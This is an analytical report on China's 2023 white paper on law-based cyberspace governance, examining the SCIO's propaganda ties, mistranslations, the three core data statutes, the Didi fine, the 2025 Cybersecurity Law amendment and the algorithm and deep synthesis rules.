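# China's 2023 White Paper on Law-Based Cyberspace Governance

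## What the white paper is and what it says

*China's Law-Based Cyberspace Governance in the New Era* is a white paper that China's State Council Information Office (SCIO) published on 16 March 2023. It contains the Chinese government's account of how it has regulated the internet by law since 1994, when the country became fully connected to it. "Law-based cyberspace governance" is the official English translation of *yifa zhiwang*, which means governing the internet according to law. The "new era" is the Communist Party's name for the period that began with its 18th National Congress in 2012, when Xi Jinping became party leader.

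A Chinese white paper explains and defends government policy. It creates no legal duties, so a regulator that wants to fine a company must rely on one of the laws the paper describes. The SCIO issues white papers on many subjects. In November 2022 it published one on what it calls a community with a shared future in cyberspace, according to *China issues white paper on community with shared future in cyberspace* (2022) by Xinhua, the state news agency. On 17 June 2026 it presented another on global governance, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

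### The office behind the paper

The SCIO formally belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet. The *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) by NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, lists it among the cabinet's administrative offices, with a note that the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department (officially the Publicity Department in English) performs its functions. The SCIO is therefore a government name that party officials use for part of their work.

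Chinese officials call this arrangement "one institution with two names". The party commission in charge of administrative structure defines it as having one legal representative, one set of resources, one leading group and one staff, with a second name for external use. China Media Project, a research group, quotes the definition and notes that official documents discuss the practice openly.

*Xi's centralisation of external propaganda*, a study by the Czech research group Sinopsis, gives the most detailed history of the SCIO. The party created the SCIO in 1991 as the state name of its External Propaganda Small Group, during a revival of propaganda work after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. From 1993 the name belonged to a separate party body, the Office of External Propaganda, which organised press conferences, guided online news, and wrote and published white papers. In March 2014 the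 party abolished that office and merged most of it into the Central Propaganda Department. China Media Project gives a simpler account, in which the SCIO and the propaganda department have been one office since 1991. Sinopsis' dating is more convincing because it draws on official organisational records and officials' biographies, but both accounts place the propaganda department behind the SCIO by 2023.

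The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, comes from the same part of the party. According to Sinopsis, it began in 2011 as another name for the Office of External Propaganda, and in 2014 it became the office of a new party group on cybersecurity, which has since been upgraded to a commission under Xi. NPC Observer lists the CAC and that commission's office as the same body. The people who chose the white paper's figures therefore work for a department whose job is to present China favourably, although this does not make the figures wrong.

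### The launch, and the paper of 2010

Three officials introduced the paper at an SCIO press conference on the day of its release. Two were from the CAC, which enforces many of the rules the paper covers. The headline of Xinhua's *China sees historical achievements in law-based cyberspace governance* (2023) came from remarks by Cao Shumin, the CAC's deputy head. Li Changxi, also of the CAC, promised further legislation on data, platforms and technology. The third official, Yue Zhongming, represented the Legislative Affairs Commission, which works on bills for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature's permanent body.

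The SCIO had covered similar topics in *The Internet in China* (2010), but with less emphasis on law. That paper also has six parts. The first two describe the growth and use of the internet, and the third is titled "Guaranteeing Citizens' Freedom of Speech on the Internet". Law appears mainly in the fourth part, as one tool of administration alongside industry self-regulation, technical controls and education. The 2023 paper is about law throughout and has no part on free speech. On that subject, it contains only a clause in which the SCIO writes that China respects netizens' right to "express ideas and exchange views", and a passage on the confidentiality of correspondence.

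The body of law had also changed. In 2010 the SCIO named ten instruments specific to the internet and telecommunications. Only one, the Electronic Signature Law, was a statute, meaning a law passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. Another was a Standing Committee decision on internet security, and the other eight came from the cabinet or ministries.

### Six parts and three periods

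The first part of the 2023 paper sets out principles, presenting Chinese internet law as "people-centered", favourable to development, suited to national conditions, innovative and open to foreign experience. It ends by offering China's experience to other countries. The second part covers legislation, the third enforcement by regulators, and the fourth the courts. The fifth describes public education about the law, including a website for teenagers where more than 190,000 schools have registered. The sixth covers diplomacy through United Nations negotiations on cybercrime, regional trade agreements, and the World Internet Conference, which China has hosted every year since 2014.

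Most of the detail is in parts two to four. The SCIO sorts the legislation by purpose: protecting users' rights, regulating the digital economy, securing networks and data, and controlling online content. The enforcement part follows a similar order and adds intellectual property. It also describes special campaigns, such as Operation Qinglang, which target chosen online problems for a limited time. Regulators used these campaigns against pornography, false information, cyberbullying and the abuse of algorithms. Penalties included warnings, fines and temporary bans on posting new content.

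The history of this legislation falls into three periods, which the SCIO ties to changes in technology:

- **1994–1999.** China connected to the internet, and lawmakers concentrated on the security of computer systems and network connections. The cabinet issued its first regulations on computer system security in 1994.
- **2000–2011.** People went online mainly through personal computers, and attention turned to internet services and their content. The Telecommunications Regulations and the Standing Committee's decision on internet security both date from 2000.
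- **2012 onward.** Mobile internet dominates, and legislation has widened into what the SCIO calls comprehensive governance. The statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information belong to this period.

The technological explanation is plausible, but the last dividing line, 2012, also has a political meaning. The party's "new era" begins that year, and at the launch Cao Shumin dated the country's achievements from the 2012 party congress. The scheme therefore credits nearly all the major statutes to Xi's time in office, which is chronologically correct.

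### How Chinese legal norms rank

In China, the word "law" covers rules of very different authority. The SCIO describes the Constitution as the foundation for five kinds of norm, and a panel in the paper names examples of each kind.

| Type of norm | Who issues it | Number named | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | 6 | Cybersecurity Law |
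| Administrative regulation | State Council | 7 | Telecommunications Regulations |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and regulators such as the CAC | 6 | Algorithm provisions, on recommendation algorithms |
| Local regulation | Local people's congresses | 5 | Shanghai's data regulations |
| Local administrative rule | Local governments | 4 | Guangdong's measures on public data |

A statute outranks an administrative regulation, which outranks everything below it in the table. The lower rows are not strictly in order of rank. Under China's Legislation Law, departmental rules and local government rules have equal force, each within its own area of authority. The law also ranks a local regulation above the rules of the government at the same level.

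A rule's legal rank determines who writes it. The legislature deliberates and votes on statutes, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can draft, issue and enforce departmental rules within the limits of higher-ranking law.

### More than 140 laws

The paper's best-known figure comes from the SCIO's statement that China "has promulgated more than 140 laws on cyberspace". Cao Shumin gave the same number at the press conference. The English translation misleadingly suggests that these are all acts of a parliament.

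The English version of the white paper uses "laws" for two different Chinese words in the same sentence. The first word in the Chinese text, *新时代的中国网络法治建设* (2023), is *lifa* (立法), which here means legislation of any rank. The second is *falü* (法律), which means statutes, the level just below the Constitution. As a result, the 140 "laws" in the English version seem to consist of "laws, administrative regulations, departmental rules" and so on, which makes little sense without the Chinese. *New Cyberspace Governance White Paper Released* (Miao, 2023), a report in the state science press, has a better translation, "more than 140 laws and regulations".

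The panel names six statutes among the 140: the laws on electronic signatures, e-commerce, cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and telecom and online fraud. At the launch, Yue Zhongming counted five specialised statutes in ten years. *Legislation framework keeping cyberspace safe* (Cao Yin, 2023) lists those five, which are the same laws without the one on electronic signatures, already on the list of 2010. The two counts are therefore consistent, and six is very probably the full number of statutes devoted to the internet, about 4 per cent of the total. The rest are lower-ranking rules, many of them perhaps local.

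Outsiders cannot reconstruct the white paper's total of more than 140 instruments, because its panel names only 28 and the paper has no full list or breakdown by rank. It is also unclear which instruments the total includes. The text describes two Standing Committee decisions, from 2000 and 2012, that do not appear in the panel.

Besides the six specialised statutes, general laws also govern the Chinese internet, and the legislature has rewritten several of them with the internet in mind. Cao Yin reports that Yue said lawmakers had also compiled the Civil Code, amended the Criminal Law and revised older laws to clarify platforms' responsibilities and protect consumers. High-ranking law has grown since 2010, from one specialised statute to six, plus the changes to general law, but the figure of 140 is a poor measure of that growth.

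The English is also more confident than the Chinese elsewhere. The English version says China has "a complete set of legal rules" on cybersecurity, while the Chinese version says it has "preliminarily formed" (初步形成) a systematic and comprehensive set. In *Government White Paper on Internet Claims Free Speech Protected* (2010), the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body, similarly found that the published English of that year's white paper did not follow the Chinese exactly, and it made its own translation.

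### What the paper offers as evidence

The SCIO had cited 220 million bloggers and more than three million posts a day as evidence that citizens enjoyed free speech online. CECC's main objection in 2010 was that access alone does not guarantee free expression, which also depends on what content the state restricts and how clearly the law defines the restrictions.

Much of the evidence in the 2023 paper has the same weakness, although the figures now mostly describe the work of officials. On competition policy, for example, the SCIO reports two cases from 2020–21, one in e-commerce and one in food delivery, in which platforms were fined a total of RMB 21.67 billion for forcing their users to deal with them exclusively. The paper does not name the companies, which were Alibaba and Meituan.

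Fines on that scale are good evidence that the state was willing to punish its largest internet companies, but much weaker evidence about ordinary enforcement. In the same panel, the SCIO reports 1,998 cases of online unfair competition in 2021, with fines totaling RMB 119 million, or roughly RMB 60,000 a case. The two big cases brought in about 180 times as much as all of these cases combined.

The SCIO concludes that enforcement contributed to "an improved market environment" and gave smaller firms more room. That may well be true, but the fines do not establish it. The paper has no figures that would help test the claim, such as changes in the number of merchants selling on several platforms at once, the commissions they paid, or the number of new competitors.

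The three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, are a somewhat stronger case. They hear 11 types of internet-related dispute, such as those over online loans and online copyright, largely online. The SCIO reports that they took in 118,764 cases and concluded 88,401 between August 2017 and October 2019. Litigants filed 96.8 per cent of the cases online. Hearings lasted 45 minutes on average and cases took 38 days, both well below the times in conventional courts. The parties accepted the first ruling in 98 per cent of concluded cases.

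The totals again measure activity, but the SCIO also compares the internet courts' speed, which matters to litigants, with that of conventional proceedings. It is hard to know how fair the comparison is, because the internet courts handle a selected range of disputes and the paper does not indicate whether the conventional cases were of the same kind. The average of 38 days can cover only cases that had ended, and about a quarter of the caseload was still open. If the open cases included the harder disputes, the average is too low.

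The SCIO also treats the 98 per cent figure as a sign of good quality, but the figure does not distinguish parties who accepted a ruling because it was fair from those who accepted it because the sum at stake was too small to justify an appeal. The data were also more than three years old when the white paper was published in March 2023. They end when the Beijing and Guangzhou courts had been open for only about 13 months.

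## The three statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information

Three of the six specialised statutes form the core of Chinese data regulation: the Cybersecurity Law (2016), the Data Security Law (2021) and the Personal Information Protection Law (2021). The white paper refers to them throughout but doesn't give article numbers or penalties. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the article numbers given here for that law are current unless marked as old.

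### The Cybersecurity Law

According to the SCIO, the Cybersecurity Law covers the security of network operation, online products and services, data, and information. Information security includes the removal of banned content as well as the confidentiality of users' data. Both are covered in the chapter on "network information security" in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the amended text by a Georgetown University research centre.

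Most duties fall on "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one (Article 76). Under the real-name registration rule in Article 26, companies that offer internet or phone access, domain names, publishing or messaging must obtain each user's true identity and refuse service to anyone who withholds it.

Stricter rules apply to critical information infrastructure, meaning systems in fields such as energy, finance, transport and telecommunications whose failure could seriously harm national security or the public interest (Article 33). Their operators must run background checks on key staff, test their security every year, and submit purchases that may affect national security to a government review (Articles 36, 37 and 40). Under Article 39 they must also keep personal information and "important data" in mainland China. They may send such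 data abroad only if their business truly requires it, and generally only after a security assessment.

Article 49 requires an operator that discovers banned material to stop its transmission, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Article 13's list of prohibited uses includes incitement to subversion, separatism, extremism and pornography, as well as harm to the nation's "reputation" and false information that disrupts economic or social order. The statute defines none of these categories, so the CECC's 2010 objection to unclear restrictions applies here too.

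The SCIO describes the protection of critical infrastructure at some length and notes that platforms must manage what their users post. It does not mention real-name registration, the storage of data in China, or Article 30, which requires operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. These omissions matter most where the SCIO says that the right to private correspondence "enjoys full protection in cyberspace". People have less than full protection if they must register with a messaging service under their real names and that service must also assist the police. The government could have defended real-name rules openly, for example as a way to catch fraudsters.

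### The Data Security Law

The SCIO presents the Data Security Law partly as an economic measure that supports research, technical standards and a data market. It also lists the law's security mechanisms, including graded protection and security review, without explaining how they work.

The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, defines "data" as any record of information, electronic or not (Article 3). Article 21 grades data by their importance to the economy and society and by the harm that a leak or misuse would cause. "Important data" receive special protection, and "core data", which concern national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, receive even stricter protection.

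The statute does not define important data but leaves regions and government departments to list it in catalogues, so a company cannot tell from the law alone which grade its data belong to. Handlers of important data must appoint someone responsible for security, send regular risk assessments to regulators and follow special rules on exports (Articles 27, 30 and 31). Breaches of the core data rules that endanger national interests carry a fine of between RMB 2 million and RMB 10 million (Article 45).

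Article 24 of the Data Security Law provides for a national security review of any data handling that affects, or may affect, national security. Review decisions are final, so the text appears to leave companies no way to appeal.

Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored on the mainland to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If a foreign court ordered a bank to produce records held in Shanghai and the Chinese authorities refused approval, the bank would have to break either the court's order or Chinese law. The maximum fine for violating Article 36 is RMB 5 million, ten times the maximum for refusing to give data to China's own police and security agencies (Article 48).

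The white paper contains nothing about core data, the finality of reviews, police access or Article 36. The omission of Article 36 is the oddest, because the SCIO devotes the paper's sixth part to international cooperation and promotes cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it chooses. Article 36 directly applies that principle and affects how foreign courts and police can cooperate with companies in China.

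### The Personal Information Protection Law

The SCIO describes the Personal Information Protection Law in more detail than the other two. It calls the law "an overall upgrading" of protection and says it gives individuals new rights, places heavier obligations on companies and sets rules for state agencies. The law's text supports much of this description.

China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021) reproduces the legislature's own English version. Under Article 13, an organisation may process personal information only on one of seven grounds. Consent is one. The others are:

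- a contract with the person, or staff management
- a statutory duty
- a public health or other emergency
- news reporting and similar work in the public interest
- information that is already lawfully public
- other circumstances set out in laws or administrative regulations

A company that relies on consent must let people withdraw it. It may not refuse service to those who decline, unless it needs the information to provide the service (Articles 15 and 16).

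Individuals can see, copy and correct their information, and in some circumstances transfer it or have it deleted. They can ask a company to explain its rules for handling that information, and sue if it rejects a request (Articles 44–50). When someone claims damages, the company must prove that it was not at fault (Article 69).

Article 24 governs automated decisions, which a program makes after assessing a person's behaviour, interests, finances or health. The process must be transparent and the result fair. The article also bans "unreasonable differential treatment" in prices, which would cover an app that charges loyal customers more because it predicts they will pay. Anyone a decision may seriously affect can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by a program alone. DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) also uses the word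 "unreasonable", which the law does not define. The SCIO lists price discrimination against existing customers among the abuses of large platforms, but it treats this as a competition issue and does not mention Article 24.

The Personal Information Protection Law also applies to state agencies, which may collect only what their legal duties require (Articles 33 and 34). They do not need consent to do so, and they need not notify people when notice would hinder their work (Article 35). If an agency breaks the law, a higher body or regulator orders it to correct the problem and disciplines the officials responsible (Article 68). The other two statutes treat state bodies in much the same way, through internal discipline instead of fines. The SCIO writes only that the law specifies how state agencies should process personal information, which is true but omits the exemptions and the milder consequences.

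Companies face much heavier penalties. In serious cases, Article 66 allows a fine of up to RMB 50 million or up to 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, and up to RMB 1 million for each responsible manager. The article does not specify which of the two company limits applies, or whether turnover means sales in China or worldwide. In English, the SCIO praises the law's "clear and strict legal liabilities". The Chinese text has only "strict" (严格), which is the safer description given these gaps.

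### The Didi fine

On 21 July 2022, eight months before the white paper, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi RMB 8.026 billion under all three statutes. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, RMB 1 million each. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (2022) contains the decision and an official's answers to questions about it.

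The CAC made 16 findings, which involved 64.7 billion items of personal information. Didi had taken nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, and had collected 107 million items of facial recognition data and 8.3 billion items from clipboards and lists of installed apps. About five-sixths of the total came from Didi analysing where passengers intended to travel without clearly telling them. The total therefore mostly reflects how often Didi ran that analysis, and is a poor measure of how much sensitive material it held.

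The CAC named the statutes but no articles, so outsiders have to infer which duties Didi broke. Didi stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text, although Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires measures such as encryption. Its excessive collection conflicts with Article 6 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which limits companies to collecting the minimum they need, and its undisclosed analysis conflicts with the duty of notice in Article 17. The role of the Data Security Law is less clear. The CAC referred to failures in data security and to data handling that "seriously affect[ed] national security", but it kept the details of the national security findings secret.

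The size of Didi's fine suggests that the CAC imposed it under the Personal Information Protection Law. The highest fixed fine in the Data Security Law is RMB 10 million. DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), a translation of the original text, gives a limit of RMB 1 million for misuse of personal information, or ten times any unlawful gains. Caixin's *Didi Fined $1.2 Billion for National Security and Data Violations* (2022) reports that Didi's 2021 revenue was RMB 178 billion, so the fine was 4.5 per cent of turnover, just below the Personal Information Protection Law's 5 per cent ceiling. The executives' fines equal the maximum for individuals in Article 66 of that law. Mingli Shi's contribution to DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* and *The Didi Case and the Party's Influence over Data Enforcement*, from New York University's U.S.-Asia Law Institute,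 also conclude that the CAC used the turnover clause.

The CAC dated the violations from June 2015, but the Personal Information Protection Law had been in force for less than nine months when the CAC announced the fine. The regulator treated the conduct as one continuing violation and did not explain how much of the penalty related to the years before the law took effect.

The case also began as a cybersecurity review rather than a privacy case. The CAC opened the review in July 2021, after Didi had listed its shares in New York, reportedly against regulators' advice. The announcement a year later does not mention the listing. MERICS, a Berlin think tank, judged in *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing's rectification of tech sector* that the real motive was national security, and that the new privacy law was convenient because it allowed a higher fine. This is a persuasive account of why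 officials investigated Didi when they did, but an investigation with a political trigger can still uncover real privacy violations.

The SCIO does not mention Didi in the white paper, even anonymously, though the case would have been the obvious example for the passage on personal information. It gave no reason, but it may have left the case out because the findings were secret, which fitted badly with a paper about government by law.

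### What the app inspections show

The SCIO cites figures on app inspections rather than the Didi case. Since 2019 the authorities have inspected 3.22 million mobile apps for illegal collection and use of personal data, and have publicly criticised or removed about 3,000, or roughly 0.1 per cent. The SCIO concludes that the campaign "effectively curbed" violations.

Readers cannot tell from the paper alone whether the percentage reflects strict or lax enforcement, because the SCIO does not report how many apps failed inspection. If 1 per cent of the inspected apps broke the rules, there were about 32,000 offenders and the authorities publicly sanctioned one in eleven, which is fairly strict. If 30 per cent broke the rules, there were almost a million offenders and the authorities publicly sanctioned only about one in 320.

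Regulators may also have dealt with many violations privately. Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law includes orders to correct and warnings among its basic penalties, so a developer that quickly fixed a fault might never appear among the 3,000. The SCIO also does not explain how inspectors chose the apps or how thorough the tests were. Its Chinese text uses the word for technical testing (检测), which could mean anything from an automated scan to a detailed examination. The 3,000 figure also combines public criticism with removal from app stores, a far heavier penalty. Failure rates from a random sample, repeated each year, would be much better evidence of compliance.

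The Didi case gives some reason to doubt that the campaign effectively curbed violations. According to the CAC, the company's violations continued through the first years of these inspections, in one of the country's best-known apps, and Didi failed to make thorough corrections when regulators told it to. One case cannot show how strict enforcement was overall.

### The Cybersecurity Law since January 2026

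The Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* names the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission and the CAC (under its party name) as the principal drafters, so the CAC, as the main regulator, helped write the penalties it applies.

The new penalties are much higher for security failures and banned content, but not for breaches of real-name registration.

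| Breach by a company | Maximum fine in March 2023 | Maximum fine since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operator neglects its security duties (Article 61, old 59) | RMB 100,000 | RMB 10 million |
| Critical infrastructure operator neglects its security duties (Article 61, old 59) | RMB 1 million | RMB 10 million |
| Operator fails to stop banned content (Article 69, old 68) | RMB 500,000 | RMB 10 million |
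| Operator fails to register real names (Article 64, old 61) | RMB 500,000 | RMB 500,000 |

The first row is open to dispute. Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a summary by its law library, caps fines for ordinary operators at RMB 2 million and reserves the RMB 10 million fine for critical infrastructure. But the third paragraph of Article 61 applies its higher fines to the acts in both preceding paragraphs, the first of which covers ordinary operators. The loss of a critical system's main functions is only an example of the "exceptionally severe" consequences that trigger the top fine. The wording does not exclude such consequences outside critical infrastructure, though they may be rare there.

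Regulators can also now fine an operator for neglecting basic security duties when they first issue a warning. Previously they could do so only if the operator refused to make corrections or caused harm. For misuse of personal information and illegal data exports, Article 71 refers regulators to other laws, under which they can impose the kind of turnover-based fine used against Didi. Liability for activity abroad was previously limited to attacks on critical infrastructure, but Article 77 extends it to any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity.

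Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) emphasised a different change, the law's first article on artificial intelligence. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. The article's second paragraph supports the use of AI in cybersecurity. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, a translation of the amending decision, shows that the legislature deleted a similar sentence about "new network technologies" from the old Article 18, so the second paragraph is largely an old provision with AI added. Article 62 of the Personal Information Protection Law already required the CAC to coordinate special rules on AI, so the subject was not new to the three statutes.

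Article 20 creates no duty that a regulator could enforce against a company. Both of its paragraphs have the state as their subject, and none of the law's penalty provisions refers to the article. Its wording on risk monitoring and supervision may give regulators a statutory basis for later rules, but those rules would have to set out the duties.

Companies that offer AI services must still obey the rest of the law, along with the other two statutes. Jin Xin's *促进人工智能健康发展* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amendment, describes a Beijing company whose app let users upload AI-generated avatars. The app demanded storage access that the feature did not need, and while running in the background it recorded which other apps people had installed or removed. Regulators warned and fined the company for collecting more personal information than it needed, which is illegal whether or not an app uses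 AI.

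## The rules on algorithms and deep synthesis

The algorithm provisions are much narrower than the three statutes, which apply to almost every company that handles data online. They are a departmental rule on how internet services use algorithms to recommend, rank and filter information, and took effect on 1 March 2022, a year before the white paper.

The regulations on algorithmic recommendations appear twice in the white paper, once in its panel of legislation and once in a passage on new business models. The English version uses "Management" in the title in one place and "Administration" in the other, so readers could mistake them for two instruments. The English version also states that new rules on algorithms, blockchain and other technologies have "filled gaps in key areas", whereas the Chinese text has the weaker claim that China is working hard to fill them (努力填补).

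The deep synthesis provisions, which cover text, images, sound and video made or altered by AI, do not appear in the paper. They had been in force for nine weeks when the SCIO published it. The SCIO gave no reason for leaving them out.

The white paper uses the term "artificial intelligence" five times but never describes AI as something that Chinese law regulates. It mentions AI as a technology for the courts, as part of an academic discipline, and as a subject for exchanges between scholars. The term also appears in the name of a university course and the title of a UNESCO recommendation on ethics. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) that the algorithm provisions do not use the term. He still treats them as the start of Chinese AI regulation, because machine learning runs most of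 the services they cover and later AI rules reuse their methods.

### Large statutes and small, fast rules

The white paper briefly describes how China drafts such rules, combining "heavyweight" legislation (大块头) with legislation that is "small, fast and agile" (小快灵). The English translation obscures this by saying that China has advanced "both the comprehensive and special laws". The heavyweights are large statutes such as the Civil Code. The small, fast rules each deal with one technology or type of business, and the SCIO's examples cover ride-hailing, algorithms, blockchain, online lending and online travel.

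The main advantage of a departmental rule is speed, since it needs no vote in the legislature. The CAC published a draft of the algorithm provisions on 27 August 2021, and four agencies signed the final version on 31 December.

Regulators can also issue a rough rule first and improve it later. Sheehan gives the example of Zao, a face-swapping app that became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release in August 2019. That November the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video, which required labels on false recordings made with deep learning but left their scope vague. Three years later, the deep synthesis provisions covered the same subject in far more detail.

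The disadvantage is that departmental rules carry weak penalties. In November 2021 the State Council capped the fines they can create at RMB 100,000 in most cases. To impose a heavier fine, regulators must find a breach of a statute or an administrative regulation.

### The algorithm provisions

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) is a translation of the final text with notes on what changed from the draft. Article 2 covers five types of algorithm:

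- generation and synthesis, as in a program that writes text
- personalised recommendation, as in a video feed
- ranking and selection, as in a list of trending topics
- search and filtering
- dispatch and decision-making, as in a system that assigns orders to delivery workers

Many of the duties concern content. Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy" (Article 6). They must give prominence to suitable material on front pages, in trending lists and in pop-up windows, and enable staff to intervene manually (Article 11). Article 14 bars them from using algorithms to manipulate those lists in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision, so in effect they may adjust trending topics only for the state's purposes.

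Companies must explain the basic principles of their recommendations, let users delete the tags used to profile them, and account for any algorithm that has a major effect on users' interests (Articles 16 and 17). Article 17 also lets users switch off personalisation. The company must offer either results that ignore the user's personal characteristics or a way to turn recommendations off, so a company that chooses the first can go on recommending whatever is popular. The draft banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", but DigiChina notes that the agencies dropped this from the final version.

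Article 20 requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to respect workers' rights to pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that set their orders, pay, hours and rewards. Article 21 bans unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits or preferences, much like the article on automated decisions in the Personal Information Protection Law.

Providers must file their algorithms if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that the services can influence opinion or move people to act. The provisions do not define either phrase. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must use the CAC's filing system to submit its name, the type and use of the algorithm, a self-assessment report and a description for publication (Article 24). If the documents are complete, the authorities must accept the filing within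 30 working days (Article 25). On paper, a company must notify the regulator but does not need permission to launch.

The penalties do not match the importance of the duties. Under Article 31, regulators first warn or publicly criticize a company that fails to file or to offer the choice in Article 17, and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it RMB 10,000 to 100,000. Article 31 does not cover the articles on delivery workers and unfair prices, for which regulators must turn to other laws under Article 32. This probably leaves delivery workers with weaker protection, since many of them, according to Sheehan, have no proper contract to base a claim on.

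### A face-swapping app under both sets of rules

The deep synthesis provisions apply to companies that provide a service, "technical supporters" that supply the technology behind it, and users. Article 23 defines deep synthesis broadly enough to include chatbots, cloned voices, generated music, altered faces and virtual scenes. Digital Policy Alert's unofficial English translation, *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, departs from the official Chinese text in a few places.

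An app might put a user's face into film clips and show other people's clips in a personalised feed. Its developer would first have to assess the security of the face-editing tool, or hire a specialist to do so (Article 15). The developer would then have to verify each user's identity, for instance through a phone or identity card number, before letting them publish anything (Article 9).

If a user uploads a photograph of a friend, the app must prompt the user to tell the friend and obtain the friend's separate consent (Article 14). The article does not require the app to check that the friend agreed. This is a weak safeguard against the most obvious abuse of such an app, although the friend could still sue under the Civil Code, which has banned using technology to forge a person's likeness since it took effect in 2021.

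The app must also review both the uploaded material and the finished clip, by machine or by hand (Article 10). The English translation extends this duty to technical supporters, but the Chinese text places it on service providers alone. Article 6 bans clips that endanger national security, damage the country's image, infringe other people's rights or contain fake news. If the app finds a banned clip, it must act against the content, keep a record, report to the authorities and penalise the user, for example by closing their account.

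A clip that passes must carry a technical mark that does not interfere with use, which in practice is usually hidden in the file (Article 16). It must also carry a conspicuous label if the public might mistake it for a real recording, and Article 17 lists face-swapping specifically. Nobody may remove or hide either label (Article 18).

The algorithm provisions apply to the feed. The developer must explain how it selects clips, offer users the choice required by Article 17 of the provisions, and avoid designs that lead users into addiction. Because a public video feed can very likely influence opinion, the developer must also file its algorithms and display the filing number in the app. The company that supplies the face-swapping technology must file as well.

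The deep synthesis provisions set no fines and rely on the penalties in other laws and administrative regulations (Article 22). One of these is the Cybersecurity Law, which since 2026 has set higher fines for failing to stop banned content. Article 13 requires app stores to check an app's security assessment and filing, and to reject or remove apps that break the rules. This may matter more to a small developer than a fine, because losing its place in the stores could end the business.

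### How scholars, journalists and companies shaped the rules

Sheehan traced individual clauses through state media, draft rules and conversations with people who had advised the drafters. Both sets of provisions began with official concern about online content. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence, but Toutiao left that decision to software. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal within days and a series of attacks on recommendation algorithms in September 2017. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

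The clause protecting delivery workers arose from pressure outside the government. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, the two dominant delivery platforms, pushed riders to run red lights and ride against traffic. The article drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times, and the CAC's draft followed in August. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article had prompted the clause, which is unusually direct evidence of how a Chinese rule originated. The authorities were less receptive to the workers themselves, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

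The research institute of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, proposed the term "deep synthesis" in a report in May 2020. Officials had been using the Chinese word for "deepfake", which the report argued stigmatised a useful technology. The new term had never appeared in state media, but the CAC adopted it in its draft of January 2022. How the term reached the drafters is unknown, so the evidence for Tencent's influence is mainly the timing. If the report did influence them, it may have partly backfired, because the CAC's definition also covered the many harmless uses that the report had described to show the technology's promise.

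Sheehan also found two possible sources for algorithm filing. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, called for a register of algorithms in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the drafting, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. It isn't certain that either influenced the requirement, and China already had a long tradition of registration systems. Unlike New York's directory, which lets citizens see what their government is doing, China's mostly lets the government see what companies are doing.

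The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single rule, and some of them draft parts of the text. This supports the SCIO's statement that scholars are "fully engaged" in internet legislation, but the CAC still decides whom to consult and which of their contributions to keep.

### Filing and enforcement

The CAC published its first list of algorithm filings, with 30 algorithms, in August 2022, and its first list of deep synthesis filings, with 41, in June 2023. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed a filing with the CAC. The growth shows that companies take the duty to file seriously, but there is no count of the services that should have filed, so the lists can't be used to work out how many ignored it.

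The published entries contain only brief, non-technical descriptions. According to Sheehan, a user manual for the filing system shows that the CAC privately asks for more, including the datasets used in training and whether the input data contain biometric information. It is unclear whether officials could use the answers. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a meeting at which CAC officials understood so little technical detail that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors.

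Some evidence suggests that the rules changed how companies behave. An engineering manager at one of the delivery platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that adjusting the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan states in its filing that its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and gives the rider the longest. These are the companies' own accounts, and the companies were under pressure from the outcry and the July 2021 guidance as well as from the provisions. Sheehan did not measure whether riders were better off, but he notes anecdotal evidence that their work remained gruelling.

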